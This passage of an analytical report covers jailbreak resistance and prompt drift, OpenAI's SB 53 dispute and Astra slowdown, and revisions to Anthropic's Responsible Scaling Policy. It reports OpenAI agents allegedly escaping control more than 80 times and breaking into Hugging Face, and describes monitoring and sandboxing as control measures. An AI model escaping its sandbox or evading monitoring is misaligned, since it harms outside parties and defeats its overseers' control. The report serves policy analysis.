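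The time needed to get past a chatbot's safeguards depends heavily on the subject. Davies reports five hours for help with biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, probably because companies put most work into the dangers that their own safety frameworks single out. The testers may have been asking for different things in 2025 and May 2026, so the drop from seven hours to six can't show whether safeguards had become weaker.

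Greater capability does not by itself make a model harder to jailbreak. Davies found that scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and credited improvements in resistance to engineering work on safeguards. The large gap between the four models in FAR.AI's test also suggests that companies are choosing different levels of protection.

Sharing a jailbreak can greatly reduce the work per user. If an expert spends seven hours on a prompt and 1,000 people then use it, that is about 25 seconds of work per user. If the company blocks it after ten people have used it, the figure is 42 minutes. How fast a company notices a new prompt may therefore matter as much as how hard the prompt was to find. In 2023, some prompts circulated for months.

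Safeguards that take hours to break stop most casual users, who will give up or never try. They are much less effective against a determined expert, for whom six hours or $300 is a small obstacle.

### Three causes of drift

Researchers use *drift* for any change over time in the prompts that a detector sees. Only some of it is adaptation to a rule.

When people rewrite a prompt because an update blocked it, the old prompt should fail first and close variants should appear soon afterwards. Some people will probably also say in their posts what they are doing. Shen and colleagues found a hint of this pattern. The average length of jailbreaks peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI also updated ChatGPT. But longer prompts didn't work significantly better, so if users were writing more in response to the updates, it may not have helped them much.

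Those three updates also made ChatGPT more capable, which is a separate reason for prompts to change. When a model starts accepting longer texts or images, people can try new kinds of jailbreaks even if its safeguards stay the same. If the safeguards haven't changed, the old jailbreaks should keep working alongside the new ones. Researchers could also compare two models with similar safeguards, only one of which has the new ability. If the new prompts appear only for the model with that ability, the ability is the more likely cause.

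Jailbreak prompts also change for reasons unrelated to safety updates, such as new users arriving, phrases going in and out of fashion, or a popular website closing. When most sharing of prompts moved to websites in September 2023, the typical jailbreak could have changed simply because different people were writing it.

Harmless prompts can serve as a comparison group, as exempt drinks did for the UK sugar levy. If a detector gets worse at recognising harmless prompts as quickly as it gets worse at recognising jailbreaks, ordinary changes in writing probably explain much of the decline. The comparison works best when both kinds of prompt come from the same users. In the data of Piet and colleagues they came from different places, so the study can show that a detector becomes less accurate over time, but not how much of the decline is due to ordinary changes in writing and how much to people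 adapting their jailbreaks.

### Policy changes and model changes

Users mostly notice changes to the model, which a company can make without announcing them. A company can also rewrite its published usage policy and leave the model unchanged. In March 2023, OpenAI's policy restricted political lobbying as a subject, but GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the questions about it that Shen and colleagues asked without a jailbreak, so users rarely needed one to get around the rule. A new policy alone should therefore lead to few new jailbreak prompts, unless users expect the model to start refusing.

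Liu and colleagues point out that when OpenAI released the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, it also announced new systems for enforcing its usage policies. If new jailbreaks followed, the people who wrote them could have been reacting to the announcement or to the model's refusals, and the timing alone can't show which.

A clear test would need a policy change during a period when the model and its filters stayed the same. Outsiders can check whether they stayed the same by sending the same questions at regular intervals. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same classification tasks every week in early 2024 and saw its results shift abruptly in mid-February. OpenAI confirmed in its release notes that it had switched users to a new version on February 16. The same check with forbidden questions and known jailbreaks would show when refusals changed.

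Researchers could then compare the growth in new jailbreaks across subjects. Suppose a company bans advice on a certain kind of investment, and new jailbreaks on that subject rise from 20 a week to 50, while those on all other subjects rise from 100 to 120. At the same 20% growth, the banned subject would have reached 24, so the other 26 a week need another explanation. If the regular checks show no change in refusals, the new policy is the best explanation, especially if people mention it in their posts. If refusals rose on the day the policy came out, the 26 could be a response to the policy or to the refusals.

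Models that anyone can download make it easier to separate the effects of new rules from those of model changes, because two services can run the same model under different terms. If one service tightens its terms, neither changes its filters, and new jailbreaks increase only among the first service's users, the increase cannot be due to a change in the model.

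## OpenAI's safety framework under California's SB 53

A usage policy sets rules for what users may do with a model. The largest AI companies also publish *safety frameworks*, which specify the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given level of dangerous capability. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but a California law, SB 53, now requires the companies to follow them.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The strictest duties apply to developers of these models that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and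 must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance.

The law leaves the content of the framework largely to the company. A framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the risks of using models internally, but the law doesn't set the thresholds or the strength of the safeguards. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days.

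The law targets catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to create weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to a California Legislature analysis. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, PolicyRisk notes. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

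### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Fortune (2026) quotes chief executive Sam Altman calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, states more cautiously that OpenAI could not rule out that the model was High, because it had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI therefore treated it as High, applying its own rules for models at that level for the first time.

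Those rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of serious software flaws. The safeguards listed for such models include High-standard protection against *misalignment* "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's wishes, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their work.

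According to the neighbouring column, which describes the risks, a model able to get past OpenAI's monitoring or isolation could undermine the company's control of every other risk, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI answered that the safeguards apply only when High cybersecurity capability comes with long-range autonomy, and that it believed the model lacked such autonomy. Nolan (2026) reported both positions in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording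 was "ambiguous", and that future versions would make the intended meaning more explicit. This is rule revision, one of the five responses to a rule, because OpenAI announced an official reading of its own rule in the same document that reported the launch.

OpenAI could have fixed the wording earlier. By December 10, 2025, eight weeks before the launch, it was planning as though new models could pose a high risk, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. The correction would have been easy, since SB 53 only requires a company to publish the change and justify it. OpenAI may plausibly have noticed the problem late, because no earlier model had triggered the rule, but it chose to launch before changing the text.

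The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Its later public actions against OpenAI were about a different matter, the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Which reading fits the text

The safeguards column does not mention autonomy, so the Midas Project is right on a plain reading. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

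OpenAI's best argument is that misalignment safeguards serve little purpose if a model can't act alone for long. The only misalignment risk the framework describes for High cybersecurity models involves long-range autonomy, and the framework directs staff to choose safeguards by first identifying how the harm could plausibly happen.

However, an appendix to the framework already covers models without long-range autonomy. It lists claims OpenAI can make to satisfy the misalignment requirement, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability". The suggested evidence is an evaluation of long-range autonomy showing that the model cannot act on its own as the threat model describes. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to meet the requirement, and OpenAI has to demonstrate it. OpenAI instead reads the requirement as applying only to models with that autonomy.

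The difference matters most when nobody knows how autonomous a model is, as in February. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and had to rely on substitutes such as TerminalBench. A spokesperson told Nolan that these substitutes had shown no such autonomy and that internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. That is some evidence against long-range autonomy, but the Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

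OpenAI also treated its two uncertainties differently. It assumed that the model had High cybersecurity capability because it couldn't rule this out, but that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no good evidence of it. These definitions overlap, since a model can qualify as High by automating a cyberattack from beginning to end, and the framework's own example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI said it could not rule out automation at the High level, so it is hard to be confident that the model lacked this autonomy. The system card also reports that testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model find new results after tens of hours of analysis, though these testers were experts who may have been guiding it.

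The Midas Project therefore has the better reading of the text, even if OpenAI has accurately described what it meant to write. That reading isn't enough to prove a violation, because the framework doesn't define "large-scale" and presents its examples of safeguards as illustrations rather than a checklist. OpenAI also had some protection in place, since it had begun monitoring its internal use of such models five months earlier. But the monitoring was *asynchronous*, meaning that it checked a model's actions without first blocking them, and OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for the safeguards report the framework calls for.

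SB 53 has an exception for statements that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable under the circumstances. This could help OpenAI against a charge of misleading the public about its compliance, but not against a charge of failing to comply, because the exception covers only statements.

### A separate framework for the law

The dispute shows why a law like SB 53 might make companies promise less. The state can penalise a company for breaking a precise rule in its framework, but not for leaving that rule out. A careful lawyer would therefore advise companies to replace firm promises with vague ones.

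On May 28, 2026, less than four months after the dispute, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is written around its legal obligations. It kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI identifies the new framework as its framework under SB 53. The document also serves as the public summary of the framework that OpenAI keeps under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

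| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Also nuclear and radiological, harmful manipulation, wider loss of control |
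| Model that can automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Requires safeguards against misuse and misalignment | Places it in Tier 2, with no specific safeguards |
| Model that can attack hardened targets in novel ways from a high-level goal alone | Halts development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Places it in Tier 3, with no specific halt |
| Internal use | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale use of High cybersecurity models | Covers some internal use, for risks from models circumventing oversight |
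| Changes | Review at least once a year | Review at least every 12 months, and publish material changes with reasons within 30 days |

The new cybersecurity tiers reuse much of the old definitions of High and Critical but omit the consequence of reaching them. OpenAI replaced it with a general rule that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless it adds enough safeguards. OpenAI decides what is acceptable, so an outsider would find it much harder to show a breach. The new framework also doesn't mention long-range autonomy, the condition OpenAI had promised to clarify in February.

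This supports the prediction about vaguer promises, but other parts of the document count against it. The new framework covers more kinds of harm, at a much lower threshold. Its promises about procedure are also firmer, and some are easy to check. For example, anyone can see whether OpenAI has published its reasons for a known change within 30 days. But SB 53 sets that deadline, so OpenAI is repeating a legal duty rather than volunteering a new one.

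The old framework wasn't especially strict either. It let OpenAI's leadership accept any risk that remained after safeguards. It also let the company lower its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. To do so, OpenAI had to acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival. Both provisions date from April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, so the law can't explain all the flexibility in OpenAI's promises.

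The February dispute may not have caused the split into two documents. OpenAI also needed to satisfy the EU, and Anthropic had already made a similar split in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This suggests that the law's approaching start date was enough to make a company separate what it must do from what it says it wants to do. The split could be meant to keep the Attorney General from enforcing ambitious promises, or it could just be a convenient way to deal with several regulators at once.

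OpenAI has also not fully separated its new framework from the old one, the *Preparedness Framework*. The new framework says that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the old one for details of how the company makes deployment decisions. A prosecutor could therefore argue that at least part of the *Preparedness Framework* still binds OpenAI, though the argument would be harder to make than it was in February.

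### Astra and the August revision

The old framework still affected what OpenAI did. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It said it would expand testing, pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, and slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

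The framework required OpenAI to "halt" further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. When Astra came close to that level, the framework still had no Critical standard for safeguards.

Slowing down is less than the framework requires. OpenAI could answer that it had not confirmed that Astra was Critical, and that its new security requirements supplied the missing standard. But it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI could also decide what would allow work to resume, even under the framework's strictest sentence.

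Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as rewriting the whole rulebook, which goes further than OpenAI's statement. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. It gave no date for a new version but described changes it had already made.

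OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. The requirement also covered every use of Astra with tools. If the monitoring flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were "expected to pause the activity".

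These commitments are much more specific than the 2025 text. The old framework required misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" without saying what that covered. The August statement specifies which models and activities need monitoring, and most of them need it even without a finding of long-range autonomy. But OpenAI only "aims" to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and its staff decide what counts as a false alarm. Outsiders would need access to the company's records to check whether it keeps these commitments, but an investigator with that access could compare the time of an alert with the time of a pause.

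In the same statement, OpenAI required stronger isolation for any workload that runs code written by a model. It also described new network controls meant to keep a break-in at one workload from being enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. A tester with access could check these controls by attempting such a break-in, and OpenAI says it is investing in automated tests of this kind. The "stronger" isolation is harder to check because the statement sets no minimum level for it.

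SB 53 is unlikely to have caused changes this expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models, whereas even a 10% chance of a $1 million penalty is an expected loss of only $100,000. OpenAI attributes the changes to the Hugging Face break-in, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its research, which are better explanations. The changes show that a company can make its promises more precise after a law makes some of them enforceable.

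The prediction is more accurate if it covers only the document that the law enforces. OpenAI's framework for SB 53 has firm procedures and flexible safety requirements, while its most precise commitments appear in the August statement. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI moved them there to avoid liability. If it did, the move protects it only partly, because SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. A false statement that monitoring already covers every evaluation could violate that ban, though a sincere plan that the company later abandons probably would not.

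### California's lawsuit

By the end of September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued the company on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

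According to the complaint, when OpenAI trained and tested experimental models, it deliberately left out or removed the protections it uses in its released models, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled these tests. The state alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. OpenAI allegedly told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The state still has to prove these allegations.

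The suit does not rest directly on SB 53. The complaint's caption cites two much older California laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as misleading ones, so the state could still use a breach of SB 53 as part of that claim.

Bonta had good reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53 focuses on very large-scale harm, and a claim that OpenAI broke its framework would have to address the framework's flexible May 2026 wording. The framework covers internal use only "in some cases", and the attack happened during internal testing and involved an unreleased model. The state also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its conduct, which could matter far more to the company than a penalty of $1 million per violation.

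Attorneys general can use the older laws without SB 53. In August, fifteen other attorneys general, not including California's, warned OpenAI in a letter that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

OpenAI's promises are still central to the California case. The state alleges that the company broke its own internal policies after repeatedly telling the public that it tested models in secure, closely monitored environments. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a similar statement in its list of security measures: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning models run in isolation with limited access to outside networks. This is far easier to compare with what happened in July than a promise to keep risk at an acceptable level.

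## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy after its first activation

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on September 19, 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months. Anthropic writes the policy, decides when a model has triggered it, and can change the text with its board's approval. The company can revise a requirement that has become inconvenient before having to meet it. It can also revise one because experience has exposed a flaw, and outsiders can't tell from the new text alone which reason led to the change.

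### The original design

The policy matched levels of dangerous capability with increasingly strict sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the original commitment as one to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

As of May 2025, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that passed this threshold needed ASL-3 deployment safeguards against misuse and ASL-3 security against theft of its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic had to treat a model as past the threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it.

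If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't, it had to replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic left the levels from ASL-4 upwards largely undefined and planned to define them later.

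The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, gives the sequence since then:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Original policy |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Less frequent full testing, less prescriptive safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New thresholds, no promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Fewer insiders covered by ASL-3 security |
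| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer research threshold, explicit freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | More power over outside reviews for the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | New research threshold, fewer staff guaranteed unredacted risk reports |

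Before any model needed ASL-3, Anthropic was already revising rules it had failed to meet. In October 2024 it admitted four lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had changed some tests without updating the policy, which the policy's text may have required it to do. It had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed one set of tests around the policy's safety margin.

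Anthropic responded to the missing techniques by tracking such gaps. It responded to the other three lapses by changing the policy, for example by extending the testing interval from three months to six. It argued that rushing made the tests worse, which is plausible, and it disclosed the lapses itself. But when a company changes rules it has failed to meet, outsiders have reason to look closely at the next change.

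### The insider footnote

The next change to attract such questions was version 2.2. Comparing the ASL-3 security section in the March 2025 text from Anthropic with the May text shows that only a footnote changed:

| Security duty | Version 2.1, March 31 | Version 2.2, May 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attackers covered | Criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, untargeted state hacking | Unchanged |
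| Insider risk to mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Insiders excluded | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Undefined | Has standing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access |
| Access controls, monitoring and audits | Required | Unchanged |
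| Staff on security work | Roughly 5–10% of employees | Unchanged |

The new definition of "sophisticated" is based on access rather than skill. An ordinary engineer who can ask for temporary access to these systems counts as a sophisticated insider, so the standard stopped covering the employees who could most easily get to the weights. The main text still listed "internal employees" among the attackers it covered, so a reader who skipped the footnote would have missed the change.

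In the changelog, Anthropic explained that the weapons threat involves many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak is more likely to cause than theft. It added that only a few employees might be able to steal the weights. For models that automate research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI itself.

The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, but theft can matter even if it is less likely than a jailbreak, because an insider who posted the weights online would also give many people an unguarded model. None of these reasons depends on anything that happened in the six weeks between the two versions.

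The most likely reason for the timing is that Anthropic would soon have to meet the standard. The change could still have been innocent, since people often notice that a requirement is badly written only when they check whether they comply with it. The changelog doesn't record whether Anthropic's controls would have met the March wording, which would be the most useful fact for judging whether the change was innocent.

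### ASL-3 in practice

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time on May 22, 2025, eight days after changing the footnote. The activation was a precaution. Anthropic had not established that the model was past the weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, as the policy required.

The main effect on users was a set of filters aimed at chemical and biological weapons, though trusted users could get exemptions. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks and had to fix new ones promptly. Its non-binding security plans from October 2024 included requiring several people to authorise access to model weights, making that access temporary, and planting fake weights to catch intruders.

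In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) counts these safeguards as the old policy's main success, because it built increasingly accurate filters to comply. The dates support this, since Anthropic was describing the filters publicly seven months before it needed them. This kind of anticipation serves the rule's purpose. Customers and governments might have pushed Anthropic towards similar filters anyway, but probably not by the same deadline.

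Activating the safeguards did not ensure that they worked. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters, according to a security blog's post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the weapons risk, though only to "low".

### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 kept the ASL-3 safeguards but dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delaying development and deployment as needed in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models that could greatly speed up research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of all competitors, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument,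 it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all close to finishing highly capable models, and only one rival has strong safeguards. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor has strong safeguards. A pause may benefit the public most in a close race with a careless rival, but that is also when it would hurt Anthropic most.

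Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Version 2.2 required, at minimum, protection against theft by state-level attackers for any model that could dramatically speed up AI development. Version 3.0 recommends comparable protection for the industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" that recommendation alone. Its own plans include ambitious security research, AI-assisted monitoring of its development work, and better tests of its models and safeguards.

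Two new kinds of document are supposed to keep Anthropic under pressure. In a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic sets public goals that are "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress toward them. *Risk Reports*, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous Anthropic's models are, what protects against the danger and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

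Version 3.0 also keeps Anthropic's legal duties in separate documents. According to a footnote, the policy doesn't use the definitions of catastrophic risk from laws such as SB 53.

### The case for the rewrite

Anthropic said it made the change because thresholds were harder to judge than it had expected, governments had moved slowly, and it might be unable to meet the highest requirements without help.

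There is good evidence that it was hard to judge whether models had crossed the policy's thresholds. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

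AI research posed the same problem. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the decision and noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Claude's results on most relevant tests had reached their ceiling, so Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

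However, uncertainty alone didn't require Anthropic to drop the pause, because under the old policy it could act as though the model had passed the threshold. This worked in May 2025 because Anthropic was able to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place. The real difficulty was meeting the requirements of the next level. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". But RAND was describing its highest security level, and version 3.0 recommends a level roughly one step lower for the most dangerous models.

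Anthropic also argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

This argument is in tension with Anthropic's claim that its policy led rivals to adopt similar ones, which suggests that one company's commitments can influence others. But Anthropic's influence over frameworks is weak evidence that anyone would have copied a pause, because a rival gives up very little by publishing a framework and could lose its market position by joining a pause.

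### Broken promises and replies

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including a promise not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. In a follow-up post, he wrote that people had relied on these promises when making important decisions.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and advocated for the changes, had already answered this objection in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast".

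Karnofsky is right that the old text allowed revision, but it began by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. A job applicant or legislator could reasonably have expected that commitment to still hold when it became hard to keep, since a promise to pause is of little use otherwise.

The timing is also suspicious, because Anthropic removed the requirement shortly before it might have applied. Anthropic openly wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. It said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. Defining them that way would have been avoision. Admitting the change was better because outsiders could see what they had lost, but it doesn't answer the complaint that they lost it.

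Mowshowitz's other main criticism is that the new policy is so flexible that it is hard to say what would violate it. Anthropic replies that public goals can still push its staff to act. It has met some of these goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic had launched its planned security research projects by April 2026, and on October 6 it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. Its October roadmap added a goal of publishing a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

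Anthropic chose these goals and judged whether it had met them, so meeting them is less convincing than meeting goals set by someone else. Anthropic's best example of a policy producing stronger safeguards also comes from ASL-3, a binding requirement.

In a post on the August risk report, reposted on bubbles.town, Mowshowitz admitted he had been wrong to doubt the value of the risk reports. He said Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

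### The research threshold in 2026

Version 3.0 of the policy set its main research threshold at a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the overall pace of progress, and Anthropic specified the overall pace in version 3.1. Version 3.4 added that constant or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools.

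A hypothetical example shows the effect of that addition. Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year. Without AI tools they would now improve by only 5, but with the tools they still improve by 10. The tools have doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not count that doubling because progress is no faster than it used to be. Progress would have to reach about 20 points a year to cross the threshold.

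Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and that constant progress is not a sign of one. But the change took effect on July 8, 2026, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

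Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed it by November. (Cotra also works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

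On November 10 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. This is evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3.4, which is that Anthropic redefined the threshold to avoid meeting it. The announcement came only four months after the redefinition, and Anthropic made the decision itself, without waiting for conclusive evidence from a current model.

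The decision did not trigger an automatic pause, but on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing down.

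The release pause supports Anthropic's claim, made explicit in version 3.1, that it could still pause without a rule requiring it to. But this pause is narrower than the one in the old policy, which covered training. The research threshold is about AI speeding up work inside the company, and holding back a public release does not by itself slow that work.

### Learning or retreat

The timing of the changes looks bad for Anthropic. It narrowed the insider duty eight days before a release that triggered it, dropped the general pause two weeks after admitting it could barely rule out a research threshold, and redefined the new threshold a week before the date when METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed it. But a company that revises its policy as it learns will also make many changes when a threshold is close, because that is when it studies the wording.

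Across all the versions, Anthropic has mostly added duties to report and explain, while mostly loosening the duties that could delay a model. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. A company that only wanted fewer constraints would have had little reason to do this. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it had redacted a report, but it also narrowed guaranteed access to the fully unredacted version from all staff with regular clearance to 200 employees.

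Anthropic could make its motives easier to judge by giving more notice of changes to the policy. The policy allows it to publish a new version as late as the day that version takes effect, which is when it announced version 3.0. If a looser rule applied only to models released several months later, the company could still correct mistakes in the policy, but the change would not help it release the model it was about to launch.

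Outside review could also help if reviewers can publish what they find. The policy requires it only if a report covers highly capable models and leaves out information needed to judge the risk. Anthropic has also allowed reviews that the policy did not require, on varying terms. It had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

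METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was less open. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers move faster. This is a sensible reason to keep the evidence from rivals, but without it the public cannot check whether Anthropic met its research threshold in November or months earlier.

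## Training-compute thresholds in the EU AI Act

The AI Act and the European Commission set thresholds for companies that offer models in the EU. A company can't reword these thresholds when a model comes close, the way Anthropic can with the ones it writes for itself. They are set as amounts of *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Companies plan their compute before a large training run, so they know roughly whether a model will exceed a threshold while they can still change the plan.

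### The lines and their duties

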